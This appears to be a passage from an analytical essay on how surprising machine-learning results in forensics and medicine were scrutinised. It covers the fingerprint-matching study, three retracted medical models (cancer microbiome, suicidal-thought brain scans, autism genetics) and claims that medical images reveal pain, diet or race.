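The reviewers' resistance did improve the work. Guo told Communications of the ACM that the team investigated what the network was using because a reviewer would not accept that such similarities could exist, and that this was how it found the role of the central ridges. But Guo also told Prisco that the researchers "just kept putting more data into it" until the evidence was incontrovertible. An editor should ask whether the test subjects' fingerprints stayed unseen through every round, because a team that adjusts its model after each look at the test results can fit the model to the test data. An editor should also ask about financial interests. Evarts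 reports that the authors declared no conflicts of interest, yet the published paper lists four of them as inventors on a patent application for the method.

### What the experts had believed

After publication, named experts objected to the paper on nearly the opposite ground from the reviewer. Christophe Champod, a professor of forensic science at the University of Lausanne, told Prisco that people had known since the early days of fingerprinting that these shapes correlate between fingers, and called the affair "a tempest in a teacup". In *Could AI improve forensics by finding similarities in fingerprints?* (Duboust), he said, "There is no discovery." Simon Cole, a criminologist and historian of fingerprinting at the University of California, Irvine, told Prisco that finding similar prints does not rebut the claim that no two are exactly alike, and that examiners always knew prints can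 be similar.

Guo answered that nobody had previously measured the resemblance systematically, traced it to ridge orientation at the centre, or built an automated system to match prints from different fingers. Guo complained in Live Science's *Forensic scientists have a new fingerprint-matching tool in their arsenal* that experts had first rejected the paper because every print is unique and were now saying "we knew this all along". The complaint is fair about the field but not about Champod or Cole, since nobody has shown that either reviewed the paper.

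Much of the quarrel comes from the word "alike". Guo and colleagues open by saying that fingerprint identification rests on an unproven assumption that no two fingerprints, even from one person, "are alike", and present their result as contrary to it. If "alike" means identical, the study found nothing contrary. If it means similar, few specialists seem to have held the assumption. At least four separate claims are involved:

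| Claim | Standing before 2024 | Effect of the study |
|---|---|---|
| No two fingers leave identical prints | Widely accepted, never proved | None |
| One person's fingers tend to share general patterns | Long known, according to Champod | Supports it and puts a number on it |
| Nobody can link prints from different fingers to one person | The reviewer's view, and true in practice | Contradicts it for clean, full prints, with many errors |
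| Minutiae on one finger reveal little about the other fingers | Implicit in how examiners work | Supports it |

The consensus on uniqueness was weaker than the reviewer implied. Kadane, in *Fingerprint science*, had already challenged it on other grounds, and *After Uniqueness* (2018) describes forensic examiners changing how they word their conclusions. Graham Williams, a forensic scientist at Hull University, told the BBC that nobody knows whether fingerprints are unique. As for similarity, Guo and colleagues cite genetic research going back to 1961 that suggests fingerprint patterns are partly inherited. An editor who had asked the reviewer for the studies behind the objection would have found little evidence against a resemblance between one person's fingerprints and some reason to expect one. The claim therefore deserved a much higher prior than "impossible", and was less revolutionary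 than announced.

It is still unclear how much of the finding is new. Guo and colleagues argue that pattern type cannot explain everything, because the network correctly matched some prints of different types, such as a loop with a whorl, but these examples don't measure how much the network adds. Comparing its score with that of a simple model that uses only each print's pattern type would answer Champod directly. Arun Ross, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, raised a different doubt with Communications of the ACM. He said that all prints are built from the same features, so a suitable choice of features will make anyone's print resemble a stranger's. That is a good reason to distrust a handpicked pair of prints, but it is a weaker objection to a test that used strangers' prints as the comparison and included only people whose prints were not in the training data.

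### One culprit among 1,000 suspects

Guo and colleagues propose the model for generating leads, not as deciding evidence in court, where forensic methods must meet legal standards. The base rate matters a great deal when the model is used for leads.

Suppose police have one print from a crime scene and a list of 1,000 suspects, one of whom left it. They also have a print from a different finger of each suspect. Assume the model correctly classifies 77% of same-person pairs and 77% of different-person pairs. (The published figure is a single accuracy, so the equal split is an assumption.) The model would then flag about 230 of the 999 innocent people and have a 77% chance of flagging the culprit. Anyone it flags has about a 1 in 300 chance of being the culprit, up from 1 in 1,000. In the balanced test, where half of all pairs matched, about 77% of the pairs the model flagged would have come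 from the same person.

In a more encouraging example from the paper, the researchers suggest that police with two prints from each of two crime scenes could narrow 1,000 suspects to about 40 likelier candidates. Extra prints do help, because the model averages the distances over all four cross-comparisons, which reduces some of the error. But to get from 300 people per culprit to 40, the likelihood ratio has to rise from about 3.3 to about 26. If the model still caught 77% of culprits, it could flag no more than about 3% of innocent people, instead of 23%.

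But the 40 is easy to misread, because it assumes an unlimited pool of suspects in which another true match always turns up eventually. The researchers chose the threshold that best balanced missed matches against false ones, then calculated how many flagged candidates an investigator would expect to go through before reaching a true match. A real pool has only one culprit, whom the model may miss. If a strict threshold caught one culprit in four and produced lists of ten names on average, the calculation would still give 40, even though three times out of four the culprit would not be on the list. To judge the tool, a police force would need to know the share of culprits missed as well as the number of leads.

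The estimate also rests on clean, full prints from the 20 test people in SD302. Crime scenes tend to yield smudged fragments, and many of the model's failures were on poor images. Sarah Fieldhouse, a forensic scientist at Staffordshire University, asked in the BBC report whether the features the model uses stay the same when skin twists against a surface, or over a lifetime. Cole doubted that examiners would often need to match prints from different fingers, since police routinely record all ten and an examiner can compare prints from the same finger. The plausible uses are working with incomplete records and linking two scenes before there is a suspect. Ralph Ristenbatt, a criminalist at Pennsylvania State University, was more hopeful and told Live Science that the method could be useful "down the road".

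### From similar to identical

The claim that fingerprints are not unique first appeared in the headline of the university's announcement. Trade and general news outlets then repeated the claim. Biometric Update's *AI innovates in forensic biometrics; finds same patterns on different fingerprints* reported that "duplicate and near-duplicate" patterns occur on one person's hand, although the study had not found this. Within days, two fingerprint specialists devoted an episode of the Double Loop Podcast, *Fingerprints Proven by AI to Not Be Unique!* (2024), to how the publicity differed from the paper.

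The error then entered the research literature. In *How Often are Fingerprints Repeated in the Population?*, a December 2024 preprint, Gold and Cuellar cite the study as evidence that prints from two different fingers "can indeed be the same", and they apply the 99.99% figure to this claim. That figure concerned a difference between average distances, and a pair of prints can be closer than average without being nearly identical.

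Their own calculation starts from the Victorian scientist Francis Galton's estimate of how many different prints are possible, and does not use the fingerprint model. It applies the birthday paradox, which says that a group of 23 people has an even chance of including two who share a birthday. They conclude that a population of 14 million has a 50% chance of containing two people with the same print. That figure assumes 2^47 possible prints, but their table of American cities assumes 2^36, about 2,000 times fewer, which would lower the population needed for a 50% chance to roughly 310,000.

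The larger problem is that they treat the chance of some two people in a city sharing a print as a limit on what a crime-scene print can prove. For Miami, with 467,963 people, they calculate that chance as 79.68%. A court needs to know the chance that somebody else in the city shares the particular print found at the scene, which is about 1 in 147,000 on their own assumption of 2^36 equally likely prints, with one print per person. Their calculation also does not measure the real weaknesses of fingerprint evidence, which include examiners' errors and poor-quality marks.

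In November 2025, nearly two years after the study was published, the forensic consultant Michael Bowers reposted an article claiming that AI had shown fingerprints "aren't truly unique". He put the warning "This title is misleading" in front of the article's title (Bowers 2025, *Forensics*).

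## Published findings that collapsed when others re-analysed the data

The fingerprint model was right about three times in four, and nobody has overturned the result. Three medical models had much better scores, but journals retracted the papers on them between 2023 and 2025, after outsiders had re-analysed each study's own data or code. One model was meant to tell cancers apart by the microbes in them, one to identify people with suicidal thoughts from brain scans, and one to diagnose autism from common genetic variants.

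### Microbes in 33 types of cancer

A few microbes, such as human papillomavirus (HPV) in the cervix and *Helicobacter pylori* in the stomach, cause cancer. The claim that tumours in general have their own microbiomes, or resident communities of microbes, goes much further. According to MDedge's *The Long, Controversial Search for a ‘Cancer Microbiome’*, researchers have confirmed microbiomes only in the mouth, gut, vagina and skin, which bacteria can easily reach from outside.

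In March 2020 Poore, Knight and colleagues reported in *Nature* that 32 of 33 cancer types have a recognisable set of microbes. They analysed 17,625 samples from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a large American collection of DNA and RNA sequences from tumours, normal tissue and blood. Most of their models were 95 to 100% accurate, and some needed only a blood sample. The study helped launch a diagnostics company, Micronoma.

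A model can easily reach high accuracy when the condition it detects is rare. Only 79 of 18,116 samples came from adrenocortical carcinoma, a cancer of the adrenal gland, so a program that always answered "no" would be right 99.6% of the time. Gihawi, Cooper and Brewer (2023) pointed out in *Caution regarding the specificities of pan-cancer microbial structure* that only five of the 33 models built on the most strictly cleaned data were significantly more accurate than always giving the same answer. This comparison is harsh, because a model built to detect a rare cancer has to allow some false alarms, but it shows that the accuracy figures proved little.

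The adrenocortical model, one of the five, caught 96% of adrenocortical cancers, and 71% of the samples it flagged were that cancer. Its most important input, by a factor of nearly ten, was *Hepandensovirus*, a virus that infects shrimp and other crustaceans. Other models relied most heavily on a grapevine virus to recognise cervical cancer, a coral disease for melanoma of the eye, and a microbe from deep-sea vents for prostate cancer. The liver cancer model made much better biological sense, because its top input was the group of viruses that includes hepatitis B, but only 40% of the samples it flagged were liver cancer.

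Gihawi, Ge and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings* that implausible species don't refute a finding by themselves. But the implausible species gave them a reason to go back to the original sequences, where they found two errors.

### Human DNA counted as bacterial

A sequencing machine reads DNA in short fragments, called reads. Poore and colleagues started with the reads that TCGA's software had not matched to the human genome. They compared these with a database of 59,974 microbial genomes, using a program that assigns a read to a microbe if at least 31 letters in a row match exactly.

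Two problems combined to cause this error. Matching to the human genome is imperfect, so the remaining reads still included an average of 1.4 to 3.3 million human reads per sample in the three cancers that Gihawi and colleagues checked. The microbial database also contained draft genomes, which are unfinished assemblies in which stretches of human DNA are sometimes mislabelled as bacterial. Since the database did not include the human genome, a human read that matched one of those stretches had no better match, and the program counted it as bacterial.

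Poore and colleagues had reported 327,985 reads of *Streptococcus* in one bladder tumour. Gihawi and colleagues re-analysed the tumour using a database of complete bacterial genomes plus the human genome, and found one read. They then recreated the error by comparing the tumour's leftover reads with all 10,270 *Streptococcus* genomes available in 2016, including drafts. About 1.43 million pairs of reads matched, and 98.1% of the matching reads were human. When they added the human genome to that database, the count fell to 10,792.

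The problem extended beyond one tumour. Re-analysis reduced the average *Streptococcus* count across 156 bladder samples from 560,000 to 36. Of the bladder entries where Poore and colleagues had reported at least ten reads, 98.5% were at least ten times too high.

### A value that marked the cancer

The second error came from normalisation, a step that adjusted the counts to remove differences between sequencing centres. In the raw data, one of the 17,625 samples had two reads of the shrimp virus, and the rest, including all 79 adrenocortical tumours, had none. After normalisation, 71 of those 79 tumours had the value 3.078874655, and only 77 other samples had that value or a lower one. A model could therefore learn to label a sample adrenocortical carcinoma whenever its value was 3.078874655 or lower. That rule catches 90% of these cancers and wrongly flags 0.4% of the other samples.

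Gihawi and colleagues tested how well a model could perform using only such values. They ran a negative control, a test that should fail if the claimed explanation is right. They kept only samples and microbes for which every raw count was zero, which left 12,803 tumours and 66 genera (groups of related species). They then replaced the zeros with the normalised values and ran the original code. If the signal came from microbes in the tumours, the models should have failed. Instead, they had a median sensitivity of 94% and a median specificity of 90%, meaning that they typically identified 94% of samples of the target cancer and correctly ruled out 90% of the other samples. Of the 32 models, 14 did at least as well as the originals.

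### The authors' defence and the retraction

The original team replied in *Oncogene* with *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation* (Sepich-Poore, McDonald and colleagues, 2024). They said the normalisation procedure never received the cancer types, so it could not have passed them on. They also analysed each sequencing centre separately and trained models on both raw and normalised counts. The two kinds of model had equivalent AUROCs and relied on similar microbes.

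They found human contamination in only 583 of the 59,963 genomes they checked, about 1%, and removing all 145 affected genera barely changed the results. They attributed the drop in bacterial counts to the critics' use of a newer and more complete human genome, unavailable in 2020, to filter the reads. They also ran the critics' procedure on the TCGA samples and still found differences between cancers.

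The point about the newer genome is a fair defence of the team's conduct, but it does not support the finding, because the reads were human whether or not anyone could tell in 2020. The 1% figure is also less reassuring than it sounds, because a few contaminated genomes can match many human reads. The critics never inspected the main database, which was too large to post online. Steven Salzberg, the senior author of the re-analysis, told MDedge that inspecting it was irrelevant to the main errors.

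Comparing raw and normalised counts within each centre was a better test because the raw counts had not been normalised, but other differences remained within each centre. In *The Landscape of Microbial Associations in Human Cancer*, Gihawi, Wood and colleagues (2025) found that the label for the site that supplied the tissue predicted the cancer type with a median AUROC of 0.92. The technical details used for the correction predicted it better, at 0.975. The correction procedure could therefore have received a very good proxy for the cancer types without seeing the types themselves. The models had a shortcut available, but these results don't show how much they used it.

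A later paper challenged the negative control. Austin and Korem (2025), in *Compositional transformations can reasonably introduce phenotype-associated values into sparse features*, argue that an empty column can acquire useful values without any leakage. Their example is a common transformation:

transformed value = ln((x + c) / g)

Here *x* is a microbe's share of the sample, *c* is a tiny constant added to avoid taking the logarithm of zero, and *g* is the geometric mean of all the shares. When *x* is zero and *c* is 0.000001, the result is −9.8 if *g* is 0.018 and −6.8 if *g* is 0.0009. If *g* differs between patients and controls, the empty column separates them because its values now depend on the rest of the sample. Austin and Korem reproduced the effect for three of the four microbes the critics highlighted, including the shrimp virus.

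Both had also worked on the *Oncogene* defence, but their argument is sound within its limits and makes the test on empty data less decisive than it first appears. They say they have not validated the original study. The human reads also remain a problem for their argument, because if most of a sample's "bacteria" were human DNA, a summary of the whole sample would mostly describe that DNA.

*Nature* retracted the paper on 26 June 2024, with the agreement of all its authors. According to the retraction notice, reprinted by the news site Retraction Watch, expert reviewers had confirmed that the conclusions "are no longer supported". By then, other papers had cited the paper 610 times, and more than a dozen studies had reused its data. One of those studies had predicted patients' survival and response to drugs. Its authors withdrew it after they re-ran their analysis with updated methods and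 could not reproduce their results (Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin, 2025, *Retraction Note*).

### What later studies find in tumours

The 2025 study by Gihawi and colleagues also looked for microbial signatures in a new dataset with smaller differences between laboratories, covering 8,908 British patients with 22 types of cancer. The median AUROC was fairly high, at 0.85, but for the typical model only 18% of the samples it flagged had the cancer in question. Colorectal cancer was the only type a model could identify reliably, with 95% of flagged samples correct. Oral cancer came next with 45%, then cancers of the upper digestive tract with 39%. All three types occur in parts of the body where bacteria normally live.

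Salzberg's group searched TCGA again with stricter filtering. The Microbiologist reports that this 2025 study of 5,734 samples found fewer microbial reads than the retracted paper, typically by a factor of about 56. The new search still detected HPV, *H. pylori* and other microbes with known links to cancer.

The dispute continues. *Systematic evaluation of TCGA tumor microbiota reveals context-dependent reliability* (Ma, Su and colleagues, 2026) compared the cleaned-up datasets from the original team and Salzberg's group. For about 20 of 24 cancer types, a cancer's profile in one dataset was closer to its profile in the other than to those of other cancers. Ma and colleagues conclude that the signatures are biological. However, both datasets come from the same tumours, so contamination at a hospital or laboratory would appear in both. Both datasets were also poor at detecting *H. pylori*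 in stomach tumours and hepatitis B in liver tumours when checked against clinical tests.

*Intratumoral bacteria are immunosuppressive and promote immunotherapy resistance* provides more independent evidence by comparing TCGA counts for mouth tumours with results from an earlier study that used a different method, sequencing a gene specific to bacteria. Counts from a careful procedure agreed with that study (a correlation of 0.73), but counts from the retracted method were unrelated to it (−0.03). So some tumours probably contain microbes that sequencing can measure. The claim that nearly every cancer has its own microbial signature lost its main support, and for tumours far from the gut and mouth, the older view looks about as well supported as it did in 2020.

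### Suicidal thoughts in 34 brain scans

The second case involved far less data. In October 2017 Just, Brent and colleagues reported in *Nature Human Behaviour* that a model could identify young adults with suicidal thoughts from functional MRI scans, which track brain activity. In the scanner, the volunteers thought about 30 words, such as "death" and "carefree". The main analysis used 17 people who had had suicidal thoughts and 17 who had not, and the model classified 31 of the 34 correctly (91%). In Retraction Watch's *High-profile paper that used AI to identify suicide risk from brain scans*, Timothy Verstynen, a psychologist at the same university as Just, said the result "kind of went against what we as a field were starting to understand".

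The researchers tested the model with leave-one-out cross-validation. They trained it on 33 people, had it classify the remaining one, and repeated this until every person had been the test case. This is a reasonable way to use a small sample, but it only protects against memorising if the test person plays no part in building the model. That condition is broken if researchers first use everyone's data to choose the model's inputs, or features. This mistake, called circular feature selection, is one of several kinds of leakage that surveys have counted across the sciences.

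The published model used six of the 30 words and five of about 25 brain regions. According to Verstynen and Kording (2023, *Overfitting to 'predict' suicidal ideation*), the original paper's supplement describes a stepwise search for the words and regions that gave the best accuracy, apparently measured on the same 34 people. There are about 12 billion ways to choose six of the 30 words, two of the 11 regions that were stable in one group and three of the 14 that were stable in the other. A stepwise search tries only a small fraction of these combinations, but it still has many chances to find one that happens to fit those 34 people.

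Pure noise shows how large the effect can be. Suppose researchers have 1,000 yes-or-no features that are really coin tosses. Each feature has a 50% chance of matching any one person's label, so the chance that it matches at least 25 of the 34 people is

[C(34,25) + C(34,26) + … + C(34,34)] / 2³⁴ ≈ 0.0045

where C(34,25) is the number of ways to choose 25 people from 34. Among 1,000 features, about 4 or 5 will do this well by luck, and each will appear to be at least 74% accurate. A majority vote of five features that each match 25 people would be right about 88% of the time if their errors were independent. On new people all of this would drop to 50%. Testing the chosen features on one person at a time would not reveal the problem, because the researchers picked them for matching all 34.

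Verstynen and Kording ran the model again with different features:

| Features | Accuracy | People classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| The published words and regions | 91% | 31 of 34 |
| The published words, all regions | 65% | 22 of 34 |
| All words, the published regions | 59% | 20 of 34 |
| All words, all regions | 41% | 14 of 34 |
| Words and regions from a new stepwise search | 32% | 11 of 34 |

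They consider the model with all words and all regions the only unbiased one. Its 41% is no better than tossing a coin. (Scores slightly below half are common in this kind of test. Leaving out one patient gives the model 16 patients and 17 controls to learn from, so a model with no real information leans towards the wrong answer.)

The critics did not reproduce the feature-selection step they suspected. Just and colleagues had not shared the exact code for it, and the critics' own search, which was also circular, found different features and scored only 32%. The critics therefore concluded only that information had probably leaked somewhere in that step. The 41% also doesn't show that brain scans contain no trace of suicidal thoughts, since two dozen uninformative words could mask a few useful ones.

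While revising their reply to the critique, the original authors confirmed that their method was flawed. According to the retraction notice, the method had overestimated the accuracy because the features "were tuned to that particular dataset". Just still maintained that "the main effect is present and clearly reliable" and said the group was preparing a corrected submission.

### What the reviewers had asked for

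The journal's reviewers had anticipated much of this. Retraction Watch's *How a now-retracted study got published in the first place* reconstructs the process from peer-review records. Three experts reviewed the manuscript in early 2017. Two called the accuracy "impressively high", but the reviewers also raised serious objections. The researchers had scanned 79 people and left more than half of them out of the main analysis, mostly because of noisy scans. One reviewer called this concerning, and another asked for a test on a separate group.

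In the revision, the authors added that the model was 87% accurate on 21 of the people they had excluded. One reviewer still thought the 34 were "cherry-picked". The other first welcomed the extra test, then noticed irregularities in it and asked for a replication in a new sample without "fudge factors". The chief editor, Stavroula Kousta, rejected the paper in July 2017 and offered to reconsider it if the authors repeated the study with new participants.

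Three months later the journal published the paper without any new participants. The paper described the 21 excluded people as "a second sample" on which the findings had been replicated. The records give no reason for the reversal, and the journal would say only that authors can appeal. An appeal probably got a sound paper published in the fingerprint case, but the reviewer in that case had declared the result impossible. This paper's reviewers had named a test that could have settled the matter, and nobody ran it before publication.

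The US National Institute of Mental Health gave Just and Brent $3.8 million for a larger follow-up study, based on an application that included the findings. Funding a larger sample is a sensible response to an uncertain result, but the institute was relying on an accuracy figure that the journal's own reviewers had doubted, and it may not have known about those doubts.

Critics objected in print or in public in 2018, 2019 and 2021, and the authors answered that a larger study was under way. Verstynen and Kording contacted the authors in April 2020 and then the journal, which received their critique on 1 September 2020. After peer review, the two heard nothing for a long time and learned the outcome only when they pressed the editor in January 2023. The journal published the critique alongside the retraction on 6 April 2023, two years and seven months after receiving it.

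Simon Eickhoff, a neuroscientist who had published the 2021 critique, saw "no fundamental difference" between the two sets of concerns. He would have preferred to leave the paper online beside its critiques. That would keep the record complete, but a reader or grant reviewer who found only the original would still see the 91% figure.

### Test subjects in the training set

The simplest error was in an autism study. In April 2021, Wang and Avillach published a model in *JMIR Medical Informatics* that diagnosed autism from common genetic variants with 88% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.955, much better than other studies. They reported randomly assigning 80% of the people to a training set and 20% to a test set, with no overlap.

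Miller, Portlock and colleagues (2025), in *Code Error in “Diagnostic Classification and Prognostic Prediction Using Common Genetic Variants”*, found that the code mistakenly used two different indexing methods to select the training and test sets. In 100 simulations, an average of 80% of the people in the test set were also in the training set. The training set contained 80% of everyone, so this is the overlap one would expect if the code chose the test set without regard to who was already in training.

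With the error fixed, the AUROC fell to 0.61 and the accuracy to 60%. This is consistent with the original result, since a model that was right about 60% of new people and 95% of the people it had trained on would score 88% on a test set where four-fifths of the people were also in the training data. The 0.61 may still be too high, because Miller and colleagues reused the 100 features from the original paper. If Wang and Avillach chose those features using data from people who ended up in the corrected test sets, some circular selection remains.

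The critics submitted their letter in September 2024, and the journal published it on 6 May 2025 together with a *Retraction* (2025). The notice says that the journal's own investigation had confirmed the errors, and that Wang and Avillach neither agreed nor disagreed with the decision.

### What outsiders needed, and how long correction took

| | Cancer microbiome | Suicidal thoughts | Autism |
|---|---|---|---|
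| Warning sign | Species that do not live in humans | 91% accuracy from 34 people | Much higher accuracy than other studies |
| Data that critics used | Count tables and original sequences | Processed scan data | Genetic data from the same collection |
| Code that critics used | Original modelling code | Partial: feature selection missing | Complete enough to find the faulty line |
| Knowledge required | Microbiology, genomics, machine learning | Statistics, brain imaging | Programming, machine learning |
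| From publication to retraction | 4 years 3 months | 5 years 5 months | 4 years 1 month |
| From critique to retraction | 10 months after the first journal critique appeared | 2 years 7 months after submission | 7 months after submission |

In the cancer and autism cases, most of the delay came before anyone submitted or published a formal critique. Once a critique existed, the autism paper collapsed the fastest, presumably because anyone could check the claim by comparing two lists of people. The cancer dispute was much harder to judge, but the critics published in other journals and did not have to wait for *Nature*. Verstynen and Kording sent their critique to the journal that had published the original paper, where it remained for half the time between the paper's publication and its retraction. Where the critics sent their work is a plausible reason for the difference in delay, but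 three cases are too few to prove it.

Domain knowledge mattered most in the cancer case. A virologist would have questioned *Hepandensovirus* at the top of a list of features, but a programmer would have had no reason to. An editor could have asked for that list in 2020 and shown it to a virologist. For the brain scans, the useful expertise was statistical. A reviewer did not need a theory of suicide to see the warning sign, which was a very high score from a tiny sample and a large choice of features.

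In all three cases, specialists or the earlier literature gave reason to find the result surprising. The surprise was useful because it led people to inspect the data, where they found errors they could describe and others could check.

All three re-analyses also depended on material the original researchers had shared. Poore and colleagues had posted their count tables and code, and Gihawi and colleagues praised them for it. Just and colleagues had shared data and some code after earlier criticism. Wang and Avillach's paper did not link to the code, but Miller and colleagues found it in Wang's public repository. Outsiders cannot make this kind of correction when a team shares nothing, so an editor or funder should not count the absence of a published critique in a finding's favour unless outsiders have had access to the data and code.

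## Signals in medical images that experts cannot see

The three retracted models failed because of mistakes in code or data handling. An imaging model can mislead people even without such mistakes, because besides disease, a scan records the patient's build, the clinic's equipment and sometimes, indirectly, the year. Researchers have predicted knee pain, diet, race and autism from images in which specialists see little or no sign of them. These results seem similar but support very different conclusions.

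### Knee pain that the standard grade misses

In the United States, Black patients with knee osteoarthritis report more pain than other patients whose X-rays look equally bad. Researchers had mostly concluded that the extra pain comes from outside the knee, for example from stress. That conclusion depends on how doctors measure the damage, usually with the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, which runs from 0 to 4. Obermeyer's *Algorithms Can Fight Bias* traces the grade to 1957 and to studies of coal miners in Lancashire that did not mention the miners' race or sex.

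Ziad Obermeyer, a health researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, and four colleagues trained a neural network to predict the pain patients reported instead of what radiologists saw. Their study, published in January 2021, used X-rays of 4,172 people from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a federally funded American project that followed volunteers who had knee osteoarthritis or a high risk of it. They built the network using data from 2,877 people and tested it on the other 1,295. It estimated a pain score between 0 and 100 from an X-ray alone.

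They then measured the racial gap in pain with a regression:

pain = a + b × (1 if the patient is Black, otherwise 0) + c × (severity of the damage)

Here *b* is the difference in pain between Black patients and others with equally severe damage. Without severity in the equation, the gap was 10.6 points. Adding the standard grade reduced it to 9.7, so the grade accounted for 9% of the gap. Using the network's score instead reduced it to 6.1, so the score accounted for 43%. The team concluded that much of the unexplained pain comes from physical features of the knee that the grade does not measure.

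The network's score does predict knee pain, but only weakly. It explained 16% of the variation in pain between knees, compared with 10% for the standard grade. That is enough to compare groups of patients, but a doctor can learn little from it about one patient.

The team also gave substantial evidence for the signal claim. When they trained the network on four of the five recruitment sites and tested it on the fifth, it accounted for an average of 31% of the racial gap, compared with 7% for the grade. The score kept most of its predictive power after they adjusted for site, visit, age, sex, weight and several other factors. It also predicted who would be in severe pain at later visits, even among patients who started with the same pain. But all five sites belonged to one project, so testing on a held-out site is weaker than external validation, and the team called for tests in independent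 populations.

Some of the 43% could also come from the network recognising race. If the network has partly learned to recognise Black patients from their X-rays and adds a few points of pain whenever it does, the regression would count those points as knee damage. It would do so because it estimates *c* by comparing patients of the same race and then applies it to the whole difference in average score between the races. The team showed that the score still predicts pain after adjusting for race. This proves that the score does more than detect race, but not that all of the 43% reflects knee damage.

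The team got a safer figure by retraining the network without any Black patients, so it could not learn that Black patients report more pain. It still accounted for 2.3 times as much of the gap as the standard grade, or about a fifth of the gap. Networks trained on mixed samples of the same size averaged 4.9 times as much. The team credits the difference to the diversity of the training data. That may be right, but a network that recognised race would produce the same pattern.

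The study makes it likely that X-rays show physical causes of pain that the grade misses, but how much of the gap these causes explain remains uncertain. The study also does not show that the score is useful for care. In a simulation, replacing the grade with the score raised the share of Black patients' knees potentially eligible for replacement surgery from 11% to 22%. The researchers called this analysis speculative because they had no data on how surgeons decide or whether the extra patients would benefit.

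### Beer, refried beans and the same X-rays

Predicting pain from an image of the knee does not prove that the pain is in the knee, though Obermeyer draws that inference in explaining the pain study. An experiment published in 2024 by Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling shows why. According to Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, they used knee X-rays from the same Osteoarthritis Initiative to train models to predict whether people abstained from beer or from refried beans. The models succeeded, with what *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* calls "moderate accuracy" for beans, although nobody believes that avoiding beans leaves a mark on the knee.

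Beans and beer serve here as negative-control outcomes. The researcher keeps the images and the method but swaps the label for one that the claimed explanation could not produce. If the model still predicts the label, something else must connect it to the images. (The negative control in the cancer microbiome dispute worked the other way round. It kept the labels and emptied the inputs.)

Hill and colleagues found several possible connections, including differences in X-ray equipment and markers of the clinical site. A model could even predict the year an X-ray was taken. Removing these cues helped only slightly, because the models then relied on others they had not used before.

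A model could also use real anatomy to predict whether someone drinks beer. Men tend to drink more beer than women and have larger knees, so a model could do better than chance by estimating a person's sex from a knee X-ray. The X-ray would contain a real anatomical signal, but the claim that beer affects the knee would still be false. A negative-control outcome can therefore reveal a bad inference, but not always a fault in the images.

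The diet result shows that being able to predict pain from a knee X-ray is not, by itself, evidence that the pain is in the knee. It also shows that the Initiative's X-rays contain cues to site, equipment and date, but not that the pain network relied on them. The pain team had held out whole sites and adjusted for site and visit, so those two cues are unlikely to explain most of its result. The pain claim also deserves a much higher prior than the diet claim, because there is an obvious way for pain to be reflected in a knee X-ray, but not for eating beans.

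Researchers could extend the negative control by putting a network's bean score into the pain regression in place of its pain score. The 43% would mean little if the bean score also accounted for a large share of the racial gap. If it accounted for almost none, the cues that reveal diet would be a poor explanation of the pain result. More generally, Hill says that when people use models to discover new patterns in medicine, "the burden of proof just goes way up".

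### Race in chest X-rays and other scans

Gichoya, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images. They describe a widespread but tacit belief among radiologists that this is almost impossible. Few researchers had tested that belief, so it deserved little weight as a prior.

| What the model received | AUROC for race |
|---|---|
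| Chest X-rays from the dataset it trained on | 0.97–0.99 |
| Chest X-rays from another dataset | 0.91–0.98 |
| Chest CT scans from another dataset | 0.87–0.90 |
| Mammograms from the hospital it trained on | 0.81 |
| Chest X-rays with added noise | 0.74–0.80 |
| Blurred chest X-rays | 0.64–0.72 |
| Only age, sex, diagnoses and build | 0.64–0.65 |
| Only body-mass index | 0.52–0.55 |

This study's external validation is much better than that of the other three. The chest X-ray networks kept most of their accuracy when moved between three large collections from different hospitals. The paper's abstract lists the mammography result as externally validated too, but all the mammograms came from one university. Obvious stand-ins for race, such as body size, predicted it much less accurately than the networks did. Networks trained on images from one type of equipment at one hospital also did well.

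Gichoya and colleagues then tried and failed to locate the information about race within the image. A network could usually predict race almost as well from one ninth of an X-ray as from the whole. After a filter had removed the broad shapes and left only fine detail, the radiologists on the team could not tell that the picture was an X-ray, but a network could still predict race from it. The researchers conclude that the information is spread throughout the image. A signal in the body might spread like that, but so would an artefact of the machine's settings, which affect every pixel.

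Later work suggests that imaging settings partly explain how models recognize race in chest X-rays. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) studied two popular chest X-ray collections and found that technical choices in taking and processing the images influence race predictions. Some of this influence reflects biases in the collections. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, cite the view, or the direction of the X-ray beam, as a major contributor. The beam can enter through the chest or the back, and hospitals often send it through the chest when patients are too ill to stand. The view can therefore indicate how sick patients were and where staff treated them.

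Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, reduced 298,827 X-rays to the percentage of pixels at each level of brightness, discarding the images' structure. Their best model still identified self-reported race with an AUROC of 0.77.

That figure may itself reflect a shortcut. It comes from pooling a public collection, MIMIC-CXR, in which about 18% of the images show Black patients, with images from three medical centres, where about 40% do. A model could therefore predict race better than chance just by recognising which images came from MIMIC-CXR. On the same task, the best models scored only about 0.60 on MIMIC-CXR alone and 0.66 on the images from the three centres together.

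Settings are probably not the whole explanation. Burns and colleagues also tested a network on complete images from one model of scanner, with tube voltage and exposure held constant, and its AUROC for race stayed at 0.99. Differences between the patients don't explain much either. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, which used the same samples as Gichoya and colleagues, reports that the Black patients were on average several years younger than the others and more often female. But in Gichoya and colleagues' tests on another collection, age and sex predicted race with an AUROC of only 0.65, even when combined with diagnoses and build.

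Other results are less consistent. Gichoya and colleagues cite a study of 1,296 chest X-rays that reached an AUROC of only 0.66, and they tentatively attribute the low score to its training method. In *An investigation into the causes of race bias*, models could distinguish Black people from white people using heart MRI scans. Their accuracy fell almost to chance when the researchers cropped the images tightly around the heart, so the information the models used was mostly outside it.

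The claim that models can predict race from scans is therefore very secure, and the old belief that scans do not reveal race is wrong. The claim that the body itself contains a signal of race is probable but vague. Gichoya and colleagues treat race as a social category and note that genetic variation within races exceeds the variation between them. A signal in the body would have to be some average difference between people who identify with different groups, perhaps arising from ancestry, living conditions or illness. Nobody has identified that difference, and some of the models' accuracy comes from how hospitals take the images.

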